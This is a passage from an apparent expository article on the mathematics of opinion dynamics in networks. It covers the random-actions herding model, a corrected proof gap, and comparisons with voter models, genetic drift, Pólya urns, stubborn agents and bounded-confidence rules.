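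With α = 0.99, the same pair can swap only for a while. After the first swap the beliefs are 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0, so each further swap has about a 2% chance of failing, and the swapping lasts about 50 rounds on average. When one agent takes the unlikely action, both agents have done the same thing, and their beliefs end up either both close to 0 or both close to 1.

α = 1 is harmless in many other networks. If at least one agent in a strongly connected network gives some weight to their own action, the group still herds. Leshem and Scaglione allowed α = 1 in their preprint without requiring this, so their theorem as first stated has exceptions.

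### Why everyone must reach the same extreme

The proof follows the influence-weighted average belief, q(t) = Σₙ πₙxₙ(t), which is the last column of the table. As in the DeGroot example, averaging doesn't change q, so only the noise is left:

q(t+1) − q(t) = α Σₙ πₙ (aₙ(t) − xₙ(t)).

Each bracket is zero on average, so q is a martingale. It also stays between 0 and 1, so it converges for the same reason a Bayesian's belief does.

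**The average can't settle while any agent's action is still uncertain.** An action taken with probability x has a variance of x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Since the agents choose independently, the variance of the next step in q is

α² Σₙ πₙ² xₙ(t)(1 − xₙ(t)).

At the start of the example this gives a typical step of about 0.12. The two steps in the table were −0.114 and +0.125.

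A martingale that can't leave the range from 0 to 1 can afford only a limited amount of such movement. Given the past, each step is zero on average, so the product of any two different steps also averages zero. The expected squared distance that q has travelled from its start is therefore the sum of the expected squared steps. That distance can't average more than q(0)(1 − q(0)), which is at most 1/4. Adding up the variances over all rounds gives

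α² πₙ² × (expected total of xₙ(1 − xₙ) over all rounds) ≤ 1/4

for every agent n. In the example, agent 1's expected total is at most 13.4. Every round in which agent 1's belief lies between 0.1 and 0.9 adds at least 0.09 to the total, so there can be at most about 150 such rounds on average in the whole endless run.

If a sum of non-negative terms has a finite average, the sum is finite with probability 1. So in almost every run, each agent's terms xₙ(1 − xₙ) have a finite sum and must shrink to zero. Each agent's belief is therefore close to 0 or close to 1 in every late round.

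A belief can't jump from near 0 to near 1, or back, in a single round. An agent whose belief is below δ can reach at most (1 − α)δ + α in one round, even if all their neighbours take action 1. This is at most 1 − δ as long as δ is no larger than (1 − α)/(2 − α). For α = 1/2, this means that a belief below 1/3 can't rise above 2/3 in one round. To move from one end to the other, a belief must therefore spend at least one round between δ and 1 − δ, and it can do that only finitely often. From some round on it stays at one end, and since δ can be as small as we like, it converges to exactly 0 or 1. The largest δ that satisfies this condition shrinks to zero as α approaches 1, which is why the theorem doesn't cover the two swapping agents.

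**Two linked agents can't settle on opposite actions.** Suppose agent 3 gives agent 2 a weight of 1/4, and agent 3's belief converged to 0 while agent 2's converged to 1. Agent 2 would take action 1 again and again, and each time agent 3 would end the round with a belief of at least 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125, so agent 3's belief couldn't converge to 0. If a strongly connected network were divided between agents heading for 0 and agents heading for 1, someone on one side would have to listen to someone on the other, so all the agents must end at the same extreme.

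The finite totals also give a herd in the strict sense, meaning that from some round on, everyone acts alike forever. If the beliefs converge to 1, the chances that an agent takes action 0 add up to a finite number, so agents take action 0 only finitely many times. Yet an agent whose belief started strictly between 0 and 1 never becomes certain, and could still have acted differently in every round. In this respect, the herd resembles those without cascades that Smith and Sørensen found in the sequential model.

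Leshem and Scaglione extend their result to weights that vary at random from round to round, as they would if colleagues didn't see every screen every day, as long as the average weights form a connected network. The argument above still works if each round's weights are independent of the past and of that round's actions. Random weights only add to the variance of q, so the limit on total uncertainty still holds, and any two agents who are linked on average will keep meeting.

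### An earlier result from the study of language

A similar theorem had already appeared in research on how populations come to share a language. Niyogi and Narayanan (2014), in *Language evolution, coalescent processes, and the consensus problem on a social network*, asked how agents could reach a common communication system through local interaction alone. Sarwate and Javidi cite a 2011 manuscript of this work and restate its main result. If agents keep passing on opinions drawn at random from their own current mix, and the weights stay constant, then with probability 1 they all converge on a single opinion, though which one is random.

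This is the random-actions model when there are two opinions and all agents replace the same share α of their old beliefs. Sarwate and Javidi's version assumes that links run both ways and that agents start out certain of an opinion. It allows agents to keep nothing of their old beliefs, so the swapping pair would be an exception to it too, though everyone keeps something in Sarwate and Javidi's own example. In their preprint, Leshem and Scaglione don't mention the language result, which probably already covered a large part of their theorem.

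*Computational Models of Linguistic Evolution*, an annotated online bibliography, describes Niyogi and Narayanan's results as exact and credits them to the "coalescent trick", a method population geneticists use to trace copies of a gene back to a common ancestor. The same idea gives a second explanation of why copiers herd.

An agent's belief is a weighted average of their neighbours' past actions and their own starting belief. The latest round has weight α, the round before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on, with the remaining weight on the starting belief. Taking action 1 with probability equal to this belief is therefore the same as using these weights to pick either a past action to copy or a fresh draw from the starting belief. Any copied action was chosen the same way, so every action traces back to a draw from someone's starting belief.

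When two agents' current actions are traced back in this way, in a strongly connected network with α strictly between 0 and 1, the two chains almost certainly reach the same past action if the history is long enough, and they are identical from there back. After many rounds, everyone is therefore almost certainly repeating a single draw from one agent's starting belief. If α = 1 and two agents copy only each other, each chain switches agents every round, so the two chains are always at different agents and never meet.

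### A gap in the 2017 proof

Leshem and Scaglione's proof begins like the one above, by showing that q converges. The steps in q must then shrink to zero, and because they are bounded, their average square across all possible runs also shrinks to zero (convergence in mean square). Leshem and Scaglione concluded from this that xₙ(1 − xₙ) goes to zero, and then that every belief converges to 0 or 1.

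Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2020), in *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics*, could follow the argument only as far as convergence in mean square. An average across runs can shrink to zero even if almost no single run settles down. For instance, suppose that in each round t, independently of the other rounds, a belief x is 0.5 with probability 1/t and 0 otherwise. The average value of x(1 − x) is 0.25/t, which goes to zero. But the probabilities 1/t add up to infinity, so in almost every run the belief keeps returning to 0.5.

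Even if x(1 − x) goes to zero in a particular run, the belief may not converge. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave the example of a belief that alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so that x(1 − x) is always zero. They also corrected the variance formula, which must condition on all the beliefs in the previous round, not only their average.

Their example is exactly what each of the two swapping agents does at α = 1, which the 2017 theorem allowed, so the gap hid a real error in the theorem's statement. Abrahamsson and colleagues assumed that α was below 1, and in 2020 they still couldn't say whether the model could then produce such a sequence. It can't, because a belief of 1 can't fall below 1 − α in one round. They left open whether the model leads to herding with probability 1, and even whether the chance of being far from consensus goes to zero.

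The limit on total variance gives a short proof that closes the gap. The 2017 argument used only that the average squared step goes to zero. The squared steps of a bounded martingale also have a finite expected sum, which is a much stronger condition. It rules out the belief that keeps returning to 0.5, because the averages in that case are 0.25/t, and their sum is infinite. Once the sum of xₙ(1 − xₙ) is finite in almost every run, the belief can't switch endlessly between the two ends, because it can move only a limited distance in one round.

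Abrahamsson and colleagues gave a longer argument in their full proof of 2024. They first used the convergence in mean square to show that, in any sufficiently late round, every belief is very probably within δ of 0 or 1. They then considered an agent with a belief near 0 who listens to an agent with a belief near 1. The second agent takes action 0 with probability at most δ. Otherwise the second agent takes action 1, which pulls the listener's belief into the middle, and this rarely happens in late rounds. Linked agents are therefore very unlikely to hold beliefs at opposite ends, so the whole group's beliefs are very probably all close to 0 or all close to 1.

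That still describes one late round at a time, and the group might conceivably leave again. To rule this out, they worked out the chance that it never does. If all N agents have beliefs below δ and all take action 0, every belief shrinks by a factor of 1 − α, which makes the same thing likelier in the next round. The chance that they all take action 0 forever is therefore at least

(1 − δ)ᴺ × (1 − (1 − α)δ)ᴺ × (1 − (1 − α)²δ)ᴺ × …

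This infinite product is above zero and approaches 1 as δ shrinks. A group that gets close enough to consensus will therefore almost certainly stay there. The same paper extends the result to some networks that aren't strongly connected, including ones with a single stubborn agent.

The product also helps explain a result that puzzled Abrahamsson and colleagues in 2020. In their simulations, they saw groups come very close to a consensus on 0 and then jump towards 1 within a few rounds, which made it hard to tell whether the model converged at all. Suppose the three agents in the example all reach a belief of 0.05, with α still 1/2. The chance that none of them ever takes action 1 again is then about 74%. In the other 26% of cases at least one of them does, and about one in twenty of all groups goes on to herd on action 1. The theorem allows such reversals, but only finitely many in any one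 run.

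## What decides which action wins, and how long does it take?

The figure of one in twenty comes from a general rule. The chance that a group herds on action 1 equals the influence-weighted average of its members' beliefs, q.

Since q is a martingale, its final value, averaged over all possible runs, must equal its starting value. In any single run the final value is either 1 or 0, and the average of something that is always 1 or 0 is the chance that it is 1. Therefore

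chance of a herd on action 1 = q(0) = Σₙ πₙxₙ(0).

The rule applies again in every round. The three agents in the worked example began at even odds. After the first round, in which only agent 1 took action 1, the chance of a herd on action 1 was 38.6%. It rose to 51.1% after the second round.

The weight on new actions, α, doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects how fast the group settles but not where. This holds only if everyone has the same α. Leshem and Scaglione remark that their arguments also cover agents with different values, but we must then divide each agent's influence weight by that agent's α and rescale the results to sum to 1. If two colleagues watch only each other, one with α = 0.1 and the other with α = 0.5, the slower one holds five sixths of the influence.

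In Leshem and Scaglione's preprint, the corollary that gives the odds mistakenly uses a plain sum of the starting beliefs instead of the weighted average. For ten agents who all start at 0.9, that sum is 9, which can't be a probability. The preprint's own definition of q includes the weights.

### One hub against ten leaves

Suppose ten colleagues watch only their team leader, and the leader watches all ten equally. This is a star network, with the leader as the hub and the colleagues as the leaves. The leader starts with a belief of 0.1 in tool 1, and the colleagues each start at 0.9. The plain average of the eleven beliefs is about 0.83.

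Each leaf gives all its weight to the hub, so the hub's influence equals that of the ten leaves combined. The hub therefore holds half the influence and each leaf holds one twentieth:

q(0) = 1/2 × 0.1 + 10 × 1/20 × 0.9 = 0.5.

The odds are even, although ten of the eleven people strongly prefer tool 1. The odds would still be even with a million leaves. The leaves can gain influence only by giving less weight to the hub's actions. If each leaf gives half its weight to its own actions, the hub's share of influence falls to one third, and the chance of a herd on tool 1 rises to 63%.

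Physicists and probabilists found the same result in an older and simpler model. In the voter model, each agent holds one of two opinions, with no degrees of belief. At each step, a randomly chosen agent copies a randomly chosen neighbour. The random-actions model is a version of this when α = 1. Each agent then takes action 1 with a probability equal to the weighted share of neighbours who have just taken it, which is the same as copying one neighbour chosen at random by weight. The main difference is that everyone copies at once, whereas voters take turns and so can't keep swapping opinions forever.

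Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, showed that an agent's influence in the voter model is proportional to its number of links. A hub that disagrees with all its leaves therefore wins half the time. They also studied the "invasion process", in which the chosen agent imposes its opinion on a random neighbour instead of copying one, and "link dynamics", in which a link is chosen at random and then one of its ends, also chosen at random, copies the other. With ten leaves, the lone hub's chance of winning is 1 in 2 under the voter rule, 1 in 11 under link dynamics and 1 in 101 under the invasion process. The hub does best under the voter rule because the leaves keep copying it, and worst under the invasion process because they keep imposing their opinions on it. We therefore can't work out who has influence from the links alone unless we also know which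 end of each link does the copying.

### What the simulations could test

Leshem and Scaglione checked the odds by simulation. They drew 5,000 random sets of starting beliefs for a random network, with average beliefs ranging from 0.2 to 0.8. Every run ended near 0 or 1, and the share that ended near 1 matched the average starting belief.

The simulation is good evidence for the all-or-nothing outcome but not for the weights. The agents' starting beliefs were independent draws with the same mean, so well-connected agents were no more likely than others to favour action 1. The weighted and unweighted averages therefore differed only by chance, and the simulation couldn't have revealed the error in the corollary. The star network with a dissenting hub would have been a better test of the weights.

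In another simulation, ten agents all started with a belief of 0.9. At each step, two randomly chosen agents met, averaged their actions and moved their beliefs towards that average. About 10% of the runs ended with everyone at 0, as the formula predicts for that starting belief (1 − 0.9 = 0.1). The starting beliefs therefore do affect the outcome, although Leshem and Scaglione call the result surprising because they would expect starting beliefs to matter a great deal.

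### Larger groups are slower, not wiser

Ten thousand agents who start at q = 0.9 also have a 10% chance of ending at q = 0. Independent errors cancel out within each round, as they do in Condorcet's vote, but not across rounds. This makes q move more slowly without changing the odds of each outcome.

The speed is easiest to calculate if all N agents start with the same belief and give equal weight to everyone, including themselves. They all see the same share of actions, so their beliefs remain equal to one another and to q. The variance of the next step in q is α²q(1 − q)/N. Since q stays the same on average, the expected value of q(1 − q) falls by exactly this variance:

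expected next value of q(1 − q) = (1 − α²/N) × q(1 − q).

The chance that two colleagues use different tools in the same round is 2q(1 − q), so expected disagreement halves over the half-life of q(1 − q).

| Group size | α | Half-life in rounds | At one round per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 27 | 5 weeks |
| 100 | 0.5 | 277 | 1 year |
| 100 | 0.1 | 6,900 | 28 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 69 million | 277,000 years |

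These are averages over many possible offices. After one half-life, some offices have all but settled and others are still near where they started.

Geneticists call this process genetic drift. In the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of drift, each gene in a new generation is a copy of a randomly chosen gene from the previous one. If there are two variants and neither has an advantage, one eventually takes over by luck, and each variant's chance of winning equals its starting share. With α = 1 and equal weights, the random-actions model is the same process, with agents in place of genes. A smaller α slows it down roughly as if the population had N/α² members.

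We can therefore use the geneticists' formula for the average time until one variant takes over. Ferretti and Ribeca (2023), in *Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms*, give it as −2N[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] generations, where p is one variant's starting share. With N/α² in place of N, ten agents with α = 0.5 take roughly 55 rounds to settle from an even start and 26 from a start at 0.9. Herds that go against the starting beliefs take longer to form. From 0.9, a herd on action 1 takes about 20 rounds on average and a herd on action 0 about 76. An observer who stopped after 30 rounds would therefore underestimate how often herds go against the starting beliefs.

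When influence is unequal, we can replace N with 1/Σπₙ², the number of equally influential agents who would produce the same amount of drift. This works as long as α is small enough for beliefs to stay close together. For the star with ten leaves, the number is 3.6, and it stays below 4 however many leaves we add.

The same number appears in the voter model. Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, found that the time to consensus is proportional to N times the square of the average number of links, divided by the average squared number of links. This equals 1/Σπₙ² when influence is proportional to links. Suppose 90 people in a group of 100 have 4 links each and the other 10 have 40 each. The ten hubs hold just over half the influence, and the group settles about as fast as a group of 33 people with equal influence. For a star, Sood and Redner's approximation gives a time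 that doesn't grow with the number of leaves. This can't be quite right, because a winning hub has to convert every leaf, but the time needed for every leaf to update at least once grows only with the logarithm of their number.

In *Fixation and consensus times on a network*, Baxter, Blythe and McKane (2008) derived an approximate formula for the time to agreement that covers genes, species, opinions and ways of speaking. It breaks down if the network has a bottleneck, such as two departments that rarely see each other's screens. They applied it to the theory that New Zealand English formed as settlers copied one another, with no variant or speaker carrying extra prestige. Under this theory, the time to agreement does not depend on who talked to whom. They judged that purely neutral copying is hard to reconcile with the historical evidence.

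### Must a large market have one winner?

Leshem and Scaglione argue from their theorem that if consumers repeatedly react to one another's choices, one product eventually wins even a large market, whatever people first thought of its quality. They also argue that a worse product has a reasonable chance of winning.

The theorem's "eventually" can be a very long time in a large group. In a market of a million equally influential customers, evenly split between two products, with α = 0.1, the average belief would typically drift by about a quarter of a percentage point over 2,500 rounds, or ten years of working days. In an office of 100, it would drift by about 24 points over the same period. The theorem holds for both, but the market would look permanently divided to anyone who studied it.

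This conclusion doesn't require equal influence. In any network, the variance of q after T rounds is at most Tα²Σπₙ²/4, and Σπₙ² can't exceed the largest single influence weight. If that weight approaches zero as the market grows, q barely moves over any fixed number of rounds. Golub and Jackson's wise crowds meet the same condition, so the large societies that would learn the truth by averaging their beliefs are also the slowest to herd when people copy actions. But if one reviewer whom everyone watches has half the influence, even a huge market can settle quickly.

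The theorem also assumes a group of fixed size, while markets often grow. Ferretti and Ribeca proved that two equally good variants can coexist forever in a population that grows exponentially, because random fluctuations shrink too fast for either to take over. If a population of 100 starts evenly split and grows by 5% per generation, their bound gives at least an 82% chance that both variants last forever. They add that no real population grows like this for long.

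They also point out that a large population magnifies any slight advantage. Suppose α = 1 and everyone gives equal weight to everyone. The better product starts with 10% of the market, and a slight preference for quality multiplies the odds that people pick it by 1.01. By the usual approximation in population genetics, this preference raises the better product's chance of winning from 10% to only 10.9% in a population of ten, but to about 86% in a population of a thousand. In a large market, then, a worse product has a good chance of winning by luck only if customers have almost no preference for quality when they choose.

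### Where the chance comes from

In the sequential model, the signals and their order are random, while in the random-actions model every action is random. Abrahamsson and colleagues stress that even someone who knew all the starting beliefs, all the weights and α couldn't predict which action will win, whereas they could predict the result of DeGroot averaging.

Suppose both offices have the same evidence, tool 1 is better, and each colleague has one signal that is right 70% of the time. In the random-actions office, a colleague's starting belief that tool 1 is better is 0.7 if the signal favours tool 1 and 0.3 if it favours tool 0. The expected starting belief is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so the group has a 58% chance of herding on the better tool, whatever its size or network. A colleague who worked alone and followed their signal would be right 70% of the time. The sequential office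 is right 84.5% of the time if people follow their own signals when the evidence is evenly balanced.

With ten equally influential colleagues, luck with the signals accounts for only about 1.4% of the variance in the outcome of the random-actions model, and the random choices account for the rest. In the sequential model, luck with the signals accounts for all of the variance except what comes from ties.

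On the first day, before anyone has seen anyone else's screen, each colleague has only a 58% chance of opening the better tool, because people who are 70% sure still pick the other tool 30% of the time. Copying doesn't lower that chance, but it makes a divided office settle on a single tool, which has a 58% chance of being the better one.

The unpredictable outcome is partly built into the model, because agents choose at random and the odds formula only returns the odds contained in the starting beliefs. But random individual choices don't have to produce a random outcome for the group. If a million people each chose tool 1 independently with a fixed probability of 0.58, the share using it would stay within about a tenth of a percentage point of 58% on most days. Copying makes each small deviation the starting point for the next round, and nothing pulls the group back, so the deviations add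 up instead of cancelling out.

The assumption that people choose at random is more reasonable for some choices than for others. In *Utterance Selection Model of Language Change*, Baxter, Blythe and colleagues study a close relative of the random-actions model. Speakers choose at random among ways of saying the same thing, according to frequencies they remember, and then shift those frequencies towards what they and their partner have just said. The researchers defend the randomness as a stand-in for many causes they don't model, since no two situations are exactly alike and speakers vary their wording almost all the time. An office worker's choice of software may also vary with the file, the deadline and whether a program crashed that morning.

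This defence doesn't guarantee that the random choices are independent, but the time calculation assumes they are. A server fault, for example, can push everyone towards tool 0 on the same day. If any two people's actions have a correlation of 0.01, given their beliefs, a million people drift about as fast as 100 independent ones. With α = 0.1, the half-life falls from 69 million rounds to about 6,900. Large markets might therefore tip much sooner than calculated for independent customers if shared news or accidents move many people at once.

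In some models, agents also see only their neighbours' actions but don't choose their own at random. *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds* (2026), for example, uses fixed thresholds to determine each agent's action from their opinion alone. Any randomness in the outcome must then come from elsewhere, such as the starting opinions, and the group may never settle on one action.

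### What "wrong" can mean without a truth

Neither action is defined as right in Leshem and Scaglione's model, although they write that it is random whether the right or the wrong outcome prevails. The model only allows the weaker claim that a run was an upset, meaning that the group herded on the action its starting beliefs made less likely. The 10% of runs that fell from 0.9 to 0 were upsets.

We can't call upsets errors without specifying which action is right and how the starting beliefs relate to it. Suppose that when groups start at 0.9, action 1 is right 90% of the time. Because the random choices don't depend on which action is right, the group settles on the right one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If everyone had taken action 1, the group would have been right 90% of the time. Of the 18% of groups that settle on the wrong action, half settle on action 1, so they look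 like the expected result. An upset leads to the right action in 1% of all groups.

A stricter standard is to compare the outcome with what the group could have concluded by pooling its evidence. Ten colleagues who each hold a belief of 0.7 in tool 1, based on independent evidence, would be almost certain of it after pooling, yet they have a 30% chance of all ending up using tool 0. The chance would still be 30% with a hundred such colleagues.

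By any of these standards, the agents' final beliefs are far too confident. Bayesians are rarely both almost certain and wrong, but a random-actions group that starts at 0.5 with no evidence ends up almost certain of one action, and half the time that action is wrong. This is a serious failure if x is a judgement about which tool is better. But under social pressure x may be closer to a habit, and a colleague can open tool 1 every morning without being sure it is better.

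## When does the group not settle on one action?

The herding theorem assumes that new actions keep the same weight forever, that everyone responds to what they see, and that people take each action with a probability equal to their belief in it. Changing any of these assumptions can leave the group divided, make it settle on a mixture of actions, or keep its behavior changing forever. Some changes still produce a herd, but the action it settles on is no longer random.

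### A memory that doesn't fade

With a constant weight on new actions, old observations lose influence over time. Suppose instead that colleagues give every day equal weight, so each belief is the average of the starting belief and the shares seen on every day since. The weight on new actions on day t is α_t = 1/(t+1), which is 1/2 on the first day, 1/3 on the second and 1/100 on the ninety-ninth.

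The influence-weighted average belief, q, is still a martingale, but its steps now get smaller. Take ten colleagues who start with the same belief and give equal weight to everyone, including themselves. By the variance calculation for constant weights, each round multiplies the expected value of q(1 − q) by 1 − α_t²/10. Over all rounds, that gives

0.975 × 0.989 × 0.994 × … ≈ 0.937.

q(1 − q) therefore keeps about 94% of its initial value forever, whereas with a constant α of 0.5 it halves every 27 rounds. If the colleagues start at 0.5, their shared belief settles at a random value with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.125. If it settles at 0.6, each keeps opening tool 1 on about six days in ten.

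An infinite product like this one stays above zero if the sum of the squared weights, α_t², is finite, and falls to zero otherwise. Whether that sum is finite therefore determines whether the group must herd. If the weights shrink too fast, the agents may not even agree.

| Weight in round t | Sum of weights | Sum of squares | Where beliefs end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, such as 0.5 | infinite | infinite | all at 0 or all at 1 |
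| 1/√(t+1) | infinite | infinite | all at 0 or all at 1, very slowly |
| 1/(t+1) | infinite | finite | at one random value in between |
| 1/2ᵗ | finite | finite | possibly at different values |

In the second row, with ten colleagues, the expected value of q(1 − q) takes about 1,500 rounds to halve and about 1.5 million to halve again. In the last row, each colleague keeps 29% of their starting belief forever, so two colleagues who start 0.8 apart and always see the same screens end up 0.23 apart.

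The third row is a networked version of the Pólya urn. *Synchronization of Reinforced Stochastic Processes with a Network-Based Interaction* (Aletti, Crimaldi and Ghiglietti, 2016) treats this urn as the standard example of a self-reinforcing process. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of red and white balls and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first draw moves the share of red 1/3 of the way towards 1 if the ball is red, or towards 0 if it is white. The second draw moves it 1/4 of the way, the third 1/5, and so on. This is the random-actions rule for a single colleague who watches only themselves. From this start, the share of red always settles, and it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1.

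The office with α_t = 1/(t+1) never settles on one tool. If everyone opens tool 0 for T days in a row, a shared starting belief of x falls to x/(T+1), so the chance that someone breaks the streak the next day is roughly 10x/(T+1). These chances add up to infinity, so someone eventually breaks it. If the weight shrinks a little more slowly, as 1/(t+1)^0.6, the squares of the weights still have a finite sum, but beliefs fall fast enough during a streak that it may never end. Whether the office settles on one tool, and which one, is then random.

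### Learning how common each opinion was

Sarwate and Javidi wanted their agents to learn the starting mix of opinions, so a herd was a failure. They simulated 25 agents on a five-by-five grid and drew each agent's starting opinion at random from four possibilities, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With a constant weight, all the agents ended up with the same opinion. With a shrinking weight, they agreed on a random mixture that matched the true mixture only on average across runs.

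Sarwate and Javidi also changed what happens when two agents meet, so that the group recovers the true mixture. In the version with two actions, if one agent takes action 1 and a neighbour takes action 0, the first agent's belief falls by α_t and the neighbour's rises by α_t. If they act alike, neither belief changes. On average, this still pulls the two beliefs together, but now their total stays the same, so the group's average can't drift by chance. If 58 of 100 agents start with a belief of 1 and the rest with 0, they all end up at 0.58.

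An agent can't give away more belief than it has, so it stays silent whenever it draws an opinion that it holds too weakly to give up what the exchange requires. The threshold for staying silent shrinks along with the weight. Without the exchange, withholding rare opinions wouldn't be enough, because copied actions would still push the total up and down.

In simulations with 100 agents, a small constant weight left a small permanent error, and a weight of 1/t² left a large one because the agents stopped learning too soon. *Asymptotic Properties of Distributed Social Sampling Algorithm* (Liu, He and Fang, 2019) extended the results on shrinking weights to networks whose links come and go at random. The agents don't all need to be connected at any one moment, as long as the links, averaged over some fixed period, connect everyone.

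The exchange rule makes sense for sensors or computers, which a designer can program to follow it. It is less plausible for people. Whenever someone opened tool 1 beside a person using tool 0, they would have to lose exactly as much confidence in tool 1 as the other person gained.

### The general conditions

Abrahamsson and colleagues (2024) had no firm answer to whether the random-actions model still reaches consensus when its weight changes over time. Aletti, Crimaldi and Ghiglietti had largely answered this in *Networks of Reinforced Stochastic Processes* (2022), although their model looks different. Each of their agents has an inclination, acts with a probability that averages its neighbours' inclinations, and then shifts its own inclination towards its action. The action probabilities in this model follow the random-actions rule exactly, with a weight that can change each round.

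Their theorem covers strongly connected networks, weights below 1, and any start except one where everyone is certain of the same action. It says that:

- if the network has no fixed cycle, the agents are certain to converge on a shared inclination exactly when the sum of α_t is infinite
- if it has one, they are certain to do so exactly when the sum of α_t(1 − α_t) is infinite.

Two colleagues who watch only each other form a fixed cycle. With a constant weight below 1, both sums are infinite, so the pair must agree. But if the weight approaches 1 quickly, as 1 − 1/(t+1)² does, the second sum is finite, and the two may keep swapping tools forever.

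Agents can agree without herding, since their shared belief might be 0.6. Crimaldi, Dai Pra and colleagues (2016), in *Synchronization and Functional Central Limit Theorems for Interacting Reinforced Random Walks*, proved that the shared belief is certain to converge to 0 or 1 exactly when the sum of α_t² is infinite. They assumed that each agent mixes its own inclination with a plain average of the whole group.

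The bound on total variance extends this result to any strongly connected network whose agents come to agree. The sum of α_t²xₙ(1 − xₙ) over all rounds must be finite, so a shared limit between 0 and 1 is impossible if the sum of α_t² is infinite. If the sum of α_t² is finite, replacing 1/10 with the largest influence weight in the product used for the ten colleagues shows that such a limit has a positive probability.

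An action's weight can also shrink because the group grows. Crimaldi and colleagues describe a population that gains one member per round, where newcomers are more likely to link to people who already have many links. In each round, everyone first comes to share the same belief, and then the best-connected member acts and pulls their neighbours towards that action. If newcomers choose whom to link to in proportion to existing links, the best-connected member's number of neighbours grows as √n, where n is the size of the population. That member's effect on the average belief then shrinks as 1/√n, which is just slow enough to guarantee a herd. If newcomers favour popular members less strongly than this, the group may never settle on one action.

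### Colleagues who never change their minds

A stubborn agent influences others but never changes. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, proved that a single stubborn agent pulls everyone to its action, whatever they believed at first. This result holds when the other agents form a strongly connected network and at least one of them gives the stubborn agent some weight.

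Suppose nine colleagues start with a belief of 0.99 in tool 1 and give equal weight to all ten people in the office, including themselves. The tenth always opens tool 0. On average, seeing the tenth colleague's screen lowers the others' belief by a fraction α/10 each round. With α = 0.5, that is 5% per round, so their expected belief falls from 0.99 to below 0.01 in 90 rounds. All nine would abandon tool 1 even if they had excellent independent evidence for it.

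Abrahamsson and colleagues first proved only that the beliefs are very probably close to the stubborn agent's action in any late round. The steady shrinking gives a stronger result, because it makes the sum of the expected beliefs over all rounds finite. The sum of the beliefs themselves is therefore finite in almost every run, so in those runs the beliefs go to zero.

A stubborn agent also moves a group toward agreement faster than random drift does. In an office of 100 equally influential people with α = 0.1, drift takes about 6,900 rounds to halve expected disagreement, but one stubborn member halves the others' expected belief in the opposing tool in about 690 rounds. The outcome is predictable because the stubborn member has all the long-run influence.

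Two stubborn colleagues with opposite habits prevent a herd. Two separate groups of leaders can also prevent one if they watch only their own members, because each group then herds independently of the other. If one group starts with q = 0.9 and the other with q = 0.6, there is a 42% chance that they settle on different tools. Abrahamsson and colleagues showed in 2024 that when this happens, anyone who follows both groups can't join a consensus. They also simulated a seven-agent network in which two followers kept fluctuating.

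Followers' beliefs keep fluctuating only if they watch someone whose actions are still random. A follower who gives half their weight to each group of leaders always sees an even split once the leaders have settled, so the follower's belief converges to 0.5 even though they keep switching tools. Now suppose there are two followers, and each gives a third of their weight to each group and a third to the other follower. Each sees a share of 1/3 or 2/3 in every round, depending on what the other follower just did. With α = 0.5, their beliefs keep moving between those values, typically about 0.1 away from 0.5.

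Crimaldi and colleagues also study agents who mix a fixed outside value, which needn't favour either tool, into every update. If the weights shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, all agents converge to exactly that value, whatever they believed at first.

With a constant weight, the result depends on the size of the group. Suppose everyone gives 2% of their weight to a review site that always rates the tools equally, at 0.5, and spreads the rest evenly over the office. With α = 0.5, the beliefs of ten colleagues have a long-run standard deviation of about 0.37. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.29, so the office spends much of its time near one extreme or the other and sometimes switches. With a thousand colleagues, the standard deviation is about 0.05, and the office stays close to an even split.

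### Ignoring people who are too far away

People may also dismiss what they see if it differs too much from what they believe. In the standard models of this behaviour, known as bounded confidence, agents see one another's beliefs and average only those close to their own. The beliefs always settle, into either one cluster or several. Leshem and Scaglione applied a similar limit to actions. Each agent compares its belief with the share of neighbours who took action 1 and updates only if the two differ by at most τ. They found that the group may then split into several herds or never settle.

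Suppose four colleagues sit in a row, and each sees only the screens next to their own and gives them equal weight. Their beliefs in tool 1 are 0, 0.45, 0.55 and 1, with τ = 0.6 and α = 0.5.

The first colleague opens tool 0 and sees only the second colleague's screen. If that screen shows tool 0, nothing changes. If it shows tool 1, the share is 1, which is too far from 0 to count. The first colleague therefore never switches tools, and neither does the fourth, for the same reason.

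The second colleague sees tool 0 on one side and the third colleague's choice on the other, so the share is 0 or 1/2. The third sees a share of 1/2 or 1. These shares are always close enough to count. On the first day, there is a 20% chance that the second opens tool 1 and the third opens tool 0, which moves their beliefs apart to 0.225 and 0.775. There is a 30% chance that they do the opposite, which moves their beliefs closer, to 0.475 and 0.525.

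The second colleague's belief stays at or below 1/2, and the third's stays at or above it. For the second to settle, the third would have to stick to one tool. But the third can become certain of tool 1 only if the second keeps opening it, and the second never has more than an even chance of doing so on any day. Their beliefs fluctuate forever, with long-run averages of 1/3 for the second and 2/3 for the third.

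Without the limit, the same row of colleagues would herd, with even odds for each tool. The limit makes the two people at the ends stubborn, even if they don't start out completely certain. If the first colleague starts with a belief of 0.1, a neighbour using tool 1 is still too far from that belief to count, while each time the colleague sees tool 0 used, the belief halves.

A tighter limit can also preserve a split between two herds. Suppose two departments have settled on different tools, and everyone gives 20% of their weight to the other department. Members of the department that uses tool 0 then see a weighted share of 0.2 using tool 1. If they ignore anything more than 0.1 away from their own belief, their beliefs will never change, and neither will those of the other department.

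### Learning only from agreement

Under a related rule, people respond only to those who act as they do. When two colleagues using the same tool meet, both move their beliefs towards it by α times the remaining distance. If they are using different tools, neither changes their belief.

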